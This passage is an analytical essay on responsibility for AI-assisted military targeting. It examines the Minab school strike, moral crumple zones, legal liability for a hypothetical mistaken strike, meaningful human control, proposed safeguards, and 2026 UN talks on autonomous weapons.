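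A United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the US government. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a US strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the failure to verify the Minab target "went beyond negligence". The Iranian newspaper Kayhan reports in *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* that the mission concluded the United States knew of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

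The mission and the American officials therefore disagree about what went wrong. The officials describe missed opportunities to discover the school. If the mission is right that US forces knew of the risk, the central failure was the decision to attack without resolving a doubt they already had. The public evidence doesn't settle what the people who approved this target knew.

### AI, people or speed?

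People had classified the site of the Minab school as military years before the strike, and neither Maven nor Claude is known to have produced that classification. Soon after the strike, many critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. They had grounds to, since Maven can suggest targets and help staff set priorities, and a process built around Maven had recommended the site as a target. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, Maven's involvement doesn't by itself explain what went wrong at Minab.

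Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information, and even an internet search would have found the school. Later events partly support him. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. But the AI he describes is different from the program Central Command was using. His article also appeared six months before officials described staff relying on Maven for a check it didn't make, a kind of failure that the explanation "humans, not AI" doesn't account for.

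Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though individual crashes attract a lot of attention. The comparison would be useful if we had similar data for targeting. Car companies can count crashes and miles driven, and there is usually little doubt about whether a crash happened, but the military keeps the number of AI-assisted strikes secret and disputes who the dead were. Albergotti also warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale, and that reviewers might approve targets without time to vet them.

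The historian Kevin Baker gives another explanation in an essay that draws on Suchman. He blames the compressed kill chain, arguing that a failure to update a record becomes lethal when an organisation removes the people who might have noticed it and the time they needed to do so. Suchman had warned in 2020 that armed forces were treating the speed of an analysis as a proxy for its validity.

The officials' account gives this explanation more support than it had in the spring. They said that the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the urgency contributed to the error, along with gaps in information, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the record was wrong for almost nine years, and for most of that time nobody was rushing to prepare this attack. Extra time would have helped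 only if reviewers had used it to look for new evidence.

### Is "human or machine" a good question?

The evidence suggests that a program did not classify the school as a military site by itself. Albergotti was right to resist the idea that it did, because a military that believed this might repair its image recognition and leave the database unchanged.

The question is mistaken when it treats blame as a fixed amount to divide between people and software. Suppose a disaster requires both a false record and a missing check. Either correcting the record or adding the check would have prevented it, so showing that people left the record uncorrected doesn't show that the software's design made no difference.

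A better approach is to ask what would probably have happened if one thing had been different.

| What might have been different | Likely effect at Minab |
|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note reached the main database | Probably decisive, if it led officials to identify the school |
| Reviewers compared a current image with an old one | Probably decisive, if they recognised the new walls and playground |
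| Maven flagged old or conflicting records | Possibly decisive, but only if someone investigated the warning |
| A civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Uncertain, even according to officials involved in the inquiry |
| Reviewers had more time but the same file | Probably little effect |
| The final approver was more sceptical | Little effect without a quick way to obtain other evidence |
| Central Command had no Maven | Uncertain; the site was probably already on a list, but staff might have prepared fewer targets for the first day |

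These judgements rest on incomplete and mostly anonymous testimony, but the two strongest candidates both concern how information moves between people and systems. The 2019 note is especially hard to reconcile with blaming humans in general, because a human saw the change and wrote it down.

The note never reached the targeting database, which supports the critics' argument that an approval depends on the system around it. It does not support the stronger suggestion in Suchman's prediction that more automation must make targeting worse. An automatic comparison of the two databases might have saved the school, and it would not have required a machine to decide who is a fighter. A rule requiring someone to look at a recent photograph before confirming any target whose record was more than a year old might also have saved it.

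The Pentagon's report could replace several of these guesses with evidence by showing how old the images in the file were, whether Maven displayed the age of the record, how the site got onto the first day's list, and how long anyone spent looking at it. It could also show how many other targets from that day had equally old records. If hundreds did and only one turned out to be a school, the United States was relying heavily on luck.

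## If agency is distributed, who can be held responsible?

A lawyer defending a commander could use the STS critique. To blame someone for a wrongful strike, we normally have to show that the strike was that person's doing. If the capacity to act belongs to a configuration of people, software and routines, the lawyer can say that the commander only approved what the configuration produced. The software company can say that it supplied only one part, and the operator can say that they saw only one screen. All of these claims might be true, and the victims' relatives would then have nobody to accuse.

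Some recent work nearly concedes the lawyer's point. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, a healthcare study that draws on Suchman, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors", human or digital, and instead arises in the relations between them. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that with autonomous weapons the machine, its developers and its operators share the decision, so no single actor can definitively be responsible. The article intends this as a warning, but a defendant could use the same argument.

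The lawyer's conclusion follows only from the strong claim that nobody can separate the contributions at all. The more defensible version of the critique lets us separate them and ask what each person did. The critics also have no reason to assign part of the blame to the machine. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm 2017) points out that some ethicists worry about responsibility gaps because they credit machines with independent agency, but STS scholars deny that machines have it.

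A practical worry remains. The more people share in a strike, the easier it is for each of them to point to the others.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame seldom disappears in a complicated system and tends to fall on whoever was nearest the controls. She takes her term from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

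One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so the pilots had to fly the Airbus A330 themselves, without the usual protections against stalling. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings met the air at too steep an angle and the aircraft stalled. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to push the nose down.

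The cockpit made this hard to work out. The control sticks didn't move or resist in response to each other, so neither pilot knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the tubes froze.

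French investigators listed the crew's responses, the crew's training and the system's feedback among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes this to US certification standards as well as careless journalism. Under those standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no certified part has failed, which leaves only the pilot to blame. An officer who approves targets is in a similar position, because a program that ranks targets has done its job once it displays a recommendation. The formal fault therefore lies with the officer who accepted it.

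Elish's evidence has limits. She studied perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and says she isn't analysing legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software caused six massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the manufacturer got the blame. The technician had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press took up the story. Elish expects blame to fall on the operator mostly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. Operators may also deserve some of the blame, as the drone crew in Uruzgan did.

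Elish's claim that the pilots took more blame than they deserved depends on a rough estimate of how much control they had. She makes that estimate by comparing what the pilots could see and do with what the designers, managers and regulators had already decided. An investigator could make the same comparison for a strike.

### What a French court made of the same crash

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because nobody could prove that their mistakes had caused the crash. The presiding judge said that ruling overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The appeal court found that Airbus had underestimated a sensor problem and failed to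 inform airline crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. The judges didn't rule out pilot error, but concluded that nothing could be held against the crew.

This is good evidence against the lawyer's argument. Accepting that many people and devices had contributed made the court more willing to convict, because it could see how earlier decisions had limited what the pilots could do. The ruling also shows that a moral crumple zone isn't permanent.

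But the convictions took 17 years, and each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, which is trivial for either. dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both planned to appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand. The judges could also rely on flight recorders, a published accident report and a law that lets courts convict companies of manslaughter. The relatives of people killed in an airstrike seldom have any of these. The Pentagon, for example, has not published its findings on Minab.

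### Answering for the arrangement

Karen Barad and Lucy Suchman argue more generally that if people draw the boundary between human and machine, and the boundary has real consequences, they should have to answer for where they put it. In her essay on agency in design, Suchman quotes Barad's conclusion that "accountability is mandatory".

In targeting, this moves scrutiny to earlier decisions. Somebody decided that "the human" in the loop would be the officer at the approval screen. Others set the score above which the software highlights a vehicle, the number of reviewers and the time each gets. These decisions usually have dates, documents and signatures, and the people who made them had more time to think than the officer. In her 2016 briefing to UN delegates, Suchman says the key question about a configuration is what conditions it provides for human responsibility and accountability.

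Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, suggests that before buying a technology, an armed force should ask whether using it would increase or reduce the degree to which anyone in the organisation can be held accountable. This is more useful than asking whether the system is autonomous, because a program that only recommends targets could still reduce accountability. If it keeps no record of the options it discarded, for instance, investigators will find it harder to show what each person should have noticed.

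Suchman adds that this accountability involves understanding what an arrangement does and who gains or loses by it, rather than identifying an author in any simple sense. This approach is sensible for a design review, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant did something the law forbids.

Kropp and Renner mark this difference by using *responsibility* for the forward-looking duty to act well and *accountability* for having to answer afterwards for what happened. In their example, researchers offer a wristband to a boy who compulsively washes his hands. It detects rising stress and prompts him to use techniques he has learned in therapy. His therapists understand little of how the device processes its data and can hardly control it, so it makes sense for them to share the forward-looking duty with technicians and parents. But if the device harmed him, his parents would want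 to know who was at fault, and naming the whole network would be a poor answer. The paper's definition of accountability requires an agent who has to answer, either a person or an organisation.

The problem is more serious in war. The boy is eager to try the wristband, and everyone around him wants him to get better. People under a drone have no part in designing the arrangement used to judge them, and they can't withdraw from it.

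### Who would be liable for one mistaken strike?

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, argues that distributed agency raises foundational legal challenges that are not straightforward to solve. How serious they are depends on the kind of liability. Suppose the rocket truck turns out to be carrying irrigation pipes, and the strike kills a farmer and his two sons, though nobody involved wanted to kill civilians.

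| Who | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, a sergeant | Confirmed the software's label after 40 seconds | The label and a score of 91 per cent, but not the original images |
| Commander, a colonel | Set the 40-second norm and approved the strike | Three of the last fifty trucks attacked had been carrying pipes |
| Software supplier | Built the recognition program and wrote its manual | The program often mistakes pipes for rockets, which the manual doesn't mention |
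| State | Bought the software and set the pace of the campaign | Nobody had tested the program on local farm vehicles |

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, an individual commits a war crime by intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused had neither. A sergeant who attacked a civilian truck because he believed it carried rockets therefore isn't guilty of this crime, even if he was careless.

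The colonel knew that 6 per cent of recent truck strikes had gone wrong, but not that this one would. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, roughly the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, as enough for a similar crime, and he might be convicted on that test. Whether recklessness is enough also matters for Minab, where UN investigators concluded that the United States had acted recklessly. The supplier's engineers are less likely to be convicted, because under the statute a person who helps with a war crime must act for the purpose of making it easier to commit. The court can't try companies.

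These people would probably escape conviction mainly because they could plead an honest mistake, as could a soldier who looked through binoculars, honestly mistook pipes for rockets and fired. But distributed agency makes convictions harder by splitting up what people know. Anyone who knew about the program's weakness, the earlier deaths and the sergeant's inability to see the images would find it hard to plead an honest mistake. In this case no one knew all three, and a criminal court judges each defendant only on their own knowledge. Kropp and Renner observe that responsibility becomes more fragmented when a network is poorly coordinated, because its members know too little about one another.

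Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard looks like a promising basis for holding the colonel responsible, since the colonel had a report of earlier mistakes and left the 40-second norm in place.

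However, the rule requires a crime by a subordinate, and the sergeant committed none. The program can't commit one either, because it isn't a person in law. This missing crime is a bigger obstacle than the division of a decision among many parties, which Oxford Political Review says obscures command responsibility. The doctrine exists precisely because armies divide their work. If, to keep their numbers up, sergeants had instead begun confirming trucks they knew were carrying pipes, and the colonel had ignored complaints about it, he could be liable however much software was involved in the strikes.

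The distribution of agency matters least for state responsibility, because the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. The farmer's relatives, or a government acting for them, wouldn't need to show which soldier was at fault, or that any soldier committed a crime.

They would still need to show that the state broke a rule, because not every mistaken attack is unlawful. The protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The state could argue that it had only 40 seconds because the truck was moving. But after three similar mistakes, it was surely feasible to let the sergeant see the original images, or to test the program on trucks loaded with pipes. The state couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the colonel, because his decisions count as its own.

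The weakness of this route is enforcement. International courts generally need a state's consent before they can hear a case against it, and relatives usually have to rely on their own government to bring one. The state may offer a payment without admitting that it did anything wrong.

A civil claim for damages doesn't require proof of a crime, so a defendant can be acquitted and still be liable. A lower French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023 but still recognised their civil liability, according to Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*.

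If the state in the example were the United States, the relatives could hardly sue the government, because federal law preserves its immunity for combat activities in wartime. The supplier is a more likely defendant, especially after the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative employed through a contractor, Fluor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army blamed Fluor's lax supervision. A badly injured soldier sued, and lower courts held that federal law barred the claim because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a contractor can't rely on the wartime setting to block such a claim when the military neither ordered nor authorised the conduct that caused the harm.

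Equipment suppliers have a separate defence, from a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch. It protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. The company in the example would probably fail the last condition because it kept quiet about the pipes. Even if it had given a warning, it would generally lose this protection if it sold the army a standard product.

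The company's best argument would be that the colonel chose to attack. The US Supreme Court left room for this argument when it said that a claim might fail if the conduct could fairly be treated as the military's own. Even if the colonel's approval had little effect on the decision, it could help the company present the strike as someone else's choice. This is a moral crumple zone with legal consequences, and it gives suppliers a commercial reason to want a human in the loop.

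The relatives would do better to sue over the missing warning, which was the company's decision alone. They would still have to prove that a warning would have changed what the army did. The *Hencely* ruling also doesn't settle whether foreign victims of a strike can sue over software, because it concerned an American soldier and a failure to supervise an employee.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that accepts distributed systems but still requires an answerable human. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and they accept it as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions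 for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The colonel's reason for attacking a truck is that it carries rockets, but the software responds to long, thin shapes, whether or not they are rockets. Tracking therefore fails in the pipes case, even though two people approved the strike. However, a defensive gun that reliably fired only at incoming missiles might satisfy this condition without anyone approving each shot.

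*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The sergeant knows he is answerable but doesn't know about the program's trouble with pipes. An engineer at the company knows about it but may think the army is responsible for anything that happens after delivery. The sergeant's sense of duty and the engineer's knowledge don't meet the requirement together, because one person must have both. The colonel comes closest, but he knows only that mistakes happen, not why.

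Like Suchman's account, this one covers designers and institutions as well as the moment of approval. But tracing gives a definite answer where Kropp and Renner's view gives a vague one. If no one qualifies, the system is not under meaningful human control, and its owners should know that before they use it. The lawyer who argues that the configuration did it is then admitting that somebody deployed a system they shouldn't have.

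Both conditions have problems. Tracking depends on which reasons count as relevant, and a commander may give a farmer's life less weight than the farmer's neighbours would. An army could cynically satisfy the tracing condition by sending a junior officer on a course about the software and having the officer sign a statement accepting accountability, which would create another moral crumple zone and leave the 40-second norm unchanged.

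In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which is mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that organisations must explicitly assign accountability to roles, because otherwise blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. He also warns that they can turn responsibility into logs, reviews and authorisations that demonstrate control only on paper. The named person therefore needs power as well as understanding. In the pipes case, that person would need to be able to lengthen the 40 seconds, or stop the army using the program on trucks until somebody had fixed it.

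### Where moral blame and legal liability part

Most people would probably blame the colonel more than the sergeant, since the colonel set the pace and knew about the earlier deaths. Military discipline could easily fall harder on the sergeant, because national military law can punish neglect of duty, and it is easier to prove that a sergeant skipped a step on a checklist than that a colonel wrote a bad checklist. The supplier was seriously wrong to leave a known danger out of its manual, but it would probably face damages at most. The ministers who set the pace of the campaign may share the moral blame without having broken any criminal law.

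A state can owe reparation even if nobody in its service deserves much blame, for example when a series of cuts, each reasonable on its own, leaves no one with time to verify targets.

Part of this mismatch is deliberate, and rightly so, because prison should require personal fault. If criminal law covered everyone who helped shape an arrangement, prosecutors could charge almost anyone, and they might well choose the people least able to defend themselves. STS critics therefore shouldn't want courts to base criminal charges on their whole account of responsibility.

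The lack of a criminal penalty for careless organisations is harder to defend. French judges could convict Airbus because French law recognises negligent killing by a company. International criminal law has no equivalent for a company whose software contributes to a mistaken strike. Armed forces could reasonably object to a broad offence of negligence in war, because soldiers have to act on poor information, and fear of prosecution might make them hide mistakes that others could learn from. That is a strong argument for protecting the sergeant, who had 40 seconds, but a much weaker one for protecting a company that had months to add a warning to its manual.

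## Should human-machine arrangements be redesigned or prohibited?

Armed forces sometimes describe their own systems much as STS scholars do. In a 2012 report on the role of autonomy, the Defense Science Board, which had criticised Patriot in 2005, advised the Pentagon to stop grading machines by "levels of autonomy". The board argued that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is, and that designers should work on how people and machines collaborate instead of treating autonomy as a property of the vehicle.

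Military planners now call people and machines working together "human-machine teaming". Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, collects examples in her January 2025 policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. In a 2018 concept note, the British defence ministry put the integration of humans, AI and robotics "at the core of future military advantage". A US Army official said that mixed formations should be more capable than the sum of their human or robotic elements. Critics who argue only that people and machines produce targeting together are therefore repeating what the Pentagon's advisers have said for years.

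Bode thinks teaming documents still misunderstand the relationship between humans and machines, because they treat the two as separate things with fixed strengths. The British note, for example, recommends giving each the tasks it does best. Sidney Dekker and other critics object that giving a machine one task changes the person's remaining tasks. If software takes over watching the road for the rocket truck, the analyst has to watch the software instead, and people are bad at staying alert for rare failures.

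The larger disagreement is about purpose. The board took the mission as given and asked how people and machines could carry it out better. Suchman's biographical note in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* describes her as concerned with "whose bodies are incorporated into military systems, how and with what consequences". A teaming specialist would want the officer to judge the truck quickly and correctly. Suchman would also ask who decided that stopping near a suspected weapons store makes a driver a possible target, and whether the force should be running such a campaign at all. Engineers could keep improving the officer's display without anyone raising these questions. The engineers could fairly reply that choosing wars is a job for elected governments, not software designers.

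### Bode's case for redesign

Bode uses "distributed agency" to mean a capacity to decide and act that arises when people and machines interact. She places different ways of working on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for machine agency. An officer might use software to organise reports, predict where a truck will go, or recommend an attack, and each use could fall at a different point.

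She proposes that armed forces first recognise that teaming creates something new, rather than adding a tool to a person. They should then map where people and software interact, decide which interactions are acceptable, and write guidelines and train staff accordingly. She suggests that machine agency may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

Mapping would be useful for drawing attention to decisions that an approval screen hides, such as who set the threshold for marking a vehicle. But processing and nomination are hard to separate. If software discards a report that places a truck elsewhere, that processing step may make the later nomination wrong.

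The spectrum is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Bode's theory, because it suggests that human and machine agency trade off against each other, while she denies that either exists separately. Some failures don't fit on the spectrum. When the analyst's note about the Minab school failed to reach the targeting database, people lost some ability to act without any machine gaining it.

Bode has a good reason for wanting armed forces to do this soon. She studies how norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate, grow out of practice. Crews of some air-defence systems already have only seconds to authorise fire, and reports from Ukraine describe loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) striking without human approval in the final stage. If such practices become routine, governments may come to treat them as the standard for adequate control before agreeing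 on any rules.

### Five changes an armed force could make

Bode leaves the detailed rules to others, but the failures described in earlier sections suggest five rules. Most of the evidence for them comes from investigations of single strikes, which can show that a safeguard was missing but not how well it would have worked.

**A minimum review time** would address approvals made too quickly for anyone to check the target. Bode cites research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that people defer to automated systems more under pressure. This finding supports giving approvers more time, but it doesn't show that a compulsory minimum would work. An officer could open a file, wait ten minutes and approve the target without checking it. If the target were a moving truck, the delay would sometimes let a real target escape, and a commander unwilling to accept that would soon find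 ways round the rule.

**Showing uncertainty and the age of the data** would help approvers who can't see a reason for doubt. The *Vincennes* and Minab cases are fairly strong evidence that such information matters. A confidence score is less helpful than it looks, because a score of 91 per cent means little if nobody has tested the program on local trucks. The date a person last confirmed the record and the number of independent sources would be more useful to them.

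Warnings can also become so common that people ignore them. Suppose 600 of a force's 1,000 targets have records more than a year old, and six of those records are wrong. A warning based on age alone would be a false alarm 99 times out of 100, and officers would learn to dismiss it. The system would work better if it blocked each of these targets until someone checked the target's record against a recent image. At five minutes each, checking all 600 would take one analyst 50 hours, or ten analysts five hours.

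The buyer also has to ask for such a feature. Officials specify how people and machines should interact during procurement, according to a summary of Stockholm International Peace Research Institute research on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. After Minab, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for spotting flaws in the intelligence. A contract could have made the company responsible for at least showing how old each record was.

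**An independent second review** would help prevent errors that arise when all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken premise. The arithmetic of shared errors and Captain Cowan's objection in Uruzgan both support it, although the latter is only one case. Ideally, the second reviewer would reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. This is probably the most expensive of the five measures, because it needs trained people who can say no without slowing down their own work.

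But even a correct objection may have no effect if nobody has to act on it. **Power to stop** means that a reviewer's objection suspends the strike until someone answers it. This power might have helped both Cowan and the pilots at Kunduz, although Cowan would also have needed a direct link to the ground commander.

This power would also need protection from career pressures. In Anbar, commandos preferred the lawyer who looked for ways to approve their raids. If reviewers depend on the people they review for promotion, few will use the power often. Commanders will reasonably want an exception for troops under fire, but Colonel Klein's false declaration at Kunduz shows that an officer could misuse it. Someone other than the officer requesting the strike should therefore confirm that the emergency is real.

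**Logging officers' reasons** for approving strikes does little for the strike in progress. It mainly helps investigators afterwards, as the Aegis recordings did after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Logs could also prevent later mistakes if staff compared the reasons for approvals with what the strikes actually hit. But officers under pressure will soon paste in the same approved sentence each time. A useful log would include rejected targets and the options the software discarded, and outsiders would regularly check a sample of entries.

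Independent review and the power to stop are the best-supported measures, and each depends on the other. The remaining measures could improve documentation without making approval any less nominal.

### The case for refusal

Suchman wants a binding prohibition on weapons that select and attack people by themselves, because she thinks they lack the situational awareness that the law presupposes. But her wider critique also applies to drone crews and target lists, which a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover because a person gives the order.

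Her chapter "Il/legal War" (2025) moves the question of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance. This offers a reply to engineers who say that choosing wars isn't their job, because if elected governments are supposed to supply the purpose, citizens and legislators need to be able to examine and refuse it. In the war with Iran, that ability looks weak. The Pentagon had published neither its revised targeting manual nor its findings on Minab. The public can have almost no control over a campaign even when officers have plenty of time and excellent data for each target.

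Democratic control isn't enough by itself, however, because voters can support a cruel war, and the people under attack don't get a vote. Legislators also can't check whether a particular truck is carrying pipes, so wider control complements good procedure but can't replace it.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can have meaningful control over AI-supported weapons. In a 2021 article, she argues that the features and logic of these systems gradually close off the space people need for moral judgement. In later work cited by Bode, she and Neil Renic argue that systematic, routine killing through such technology reduces the moral agency of both its users and its victims. For example, an officer who sees a driver only as the third entry on a ranked list may stop thinking of the decision as one about a person's life.

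This is a plausible account of what repetition does to people, and it explains why a longer review might not help. But it also applies to targeting done with index cards and PowerPoint. Staff in Anbar produced targets routinely with ordinary office software, so it isn't clear how much of the problem is specific to AI. The argument also doesn't show that every design must fail. The lawyer in Uruzgan made a serious legal judgement while looking at a screen in a remote command post. Schwarz could fairly answer that the lawyer had one convoy to consider and had not been given a ranking, but that would be an argument against long ranked lists and high quotas more than against control as such.

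A third argument for refusal concerns the research behind these systems. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Suchman studied the Pentagon's calls for academic research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those aimed at AI researchers. They argue that calls for "basic" research draw scholars into a military agenda while letting them avoid the moral questions that openly military work would raise.

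They also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, funders praise the progress of some military technology, admit that a difficulty remains, and use the difficulty to justify more research. If software can't tell fighters from farmers, one response is to stop using it for that purpose, and another is to fund a better classifier. Funders favour the second response in these calls, so reformers who point out a flaw may be helping to justify more research.

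The study shows what the funder wanted and how it described that goal, but a call for proposals doesn't establish what researchers built or whether any force used it. Some small problems are also solvable, and an engineer who stops a system from mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles has saved lives, regardless of why the work was funded.

### What states had agreed by the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified it, and any one of them can block a decision.

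A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument", meaning material for a future agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting. Delegates had stopped the clock to finish, and the group's meeting ended early the next morning.

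Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A few weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed those last four among the requirements that states must keep. Explainability would have helped an approver question a recommendation, and traceability would have helped investigators find its source.

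States also disagree about what control requires. In March the US delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to a campaign group's account (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Türkiye put on record that it doesn't read the text as creating new legal standards or requiring constant direct control.

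The draft text does not seem to cover most decision-support systems. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded that coverage depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack by itself would therefore be included even if its makers meant it for another role. But a program that only ranks trucks can't engage a target, so this wording excludes it, as the Pentagon's directive apparently does.

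The final draft also made an exception for weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack had themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that the exception would not apply if people named a class of targets and let the system decide which objects belonged to it.

That limit is sensible, but its effect depends on what counts as a person "determining" a target. If an officer accepts a recommendation to target a truck after 20 seconds, the officer has formally chosen it. The critics' objection to the human in the loop would then apply to the treaty's definition, since a nominal approval might take a weapon outside it. Delegates recognized some of this danger. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, Bangladesh asks for wording that would make people choose each target in a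 group. Ireland warns that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. But the exchange was about weapons already on their way, and much less about how the operator reached the assessment.

An earlier dispute over the word "identify" came closer to that question. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that some delegates took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others took it to mean drawing up the profile. The ICRC feared that the second reading would exclude the many weapons that can't generate their own profiles. For STS scholars, whoever writes the profile has already made much of the decision about who will be attacked.

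The ICRC also wanted two rules that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or aimed at profiles that represent people, which is close to Suchman's position. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC reasons that a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time of the strike. This rule would also prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking the rocket truck, because an ordinary truck becomes a military objective only through its use.

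By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November.

On 21 November 2026 the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments. At the end of 2026 there was still no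 treaty on autonomous weapons and no ban. The agreed process was about weapons, and there was little sign that it would extend to the software that most of the recent controversy concerns.

### Where each side is weakest

Reformers can point out that a ban on autonomous weapons would not have saved anyone in Uruzgan, at Kunduz or in Minab, because people gave the orders in all three places. A wider ban would have to specify which ways of sharing work between people and machines it forbids, since forbidding all of them would rule out radar, maps and the work of the navigators on the *Palau*. Suchman's theory explains why such boundaries matter but doesn't determine where to draw them. A ban on weapons that select people has a clear boundary, but it would leave most current targeting unchanged.

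Supporters of prohibition object to redesign because an armed force can cancel its own safeguards whenever they become inconvenient. Pete Hegseth, for example, could cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams without breaking a treaty. Even safeguards that last may do harm if they make strikes easier to justify, because a force that trusts them may attack more often.

Reformers could answer part of this by writing procedures into law. A treaty could both ban certain weapons and require independent review of recommended targets, so the two positions are partly compatible. They conflict when the safeguards fail. Suppose an army plants 100 known errors among its recommended targets in an exercise, and its officers catch only 30 even with every improvement in place. A reformer may want another redesign, and there will always be a plausible one to try. Suchman would say the army should stop using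 the system to select targets. Unless reformers say beforehand what result would make them agree, they can keep redesigning the system without ever having to reject it.
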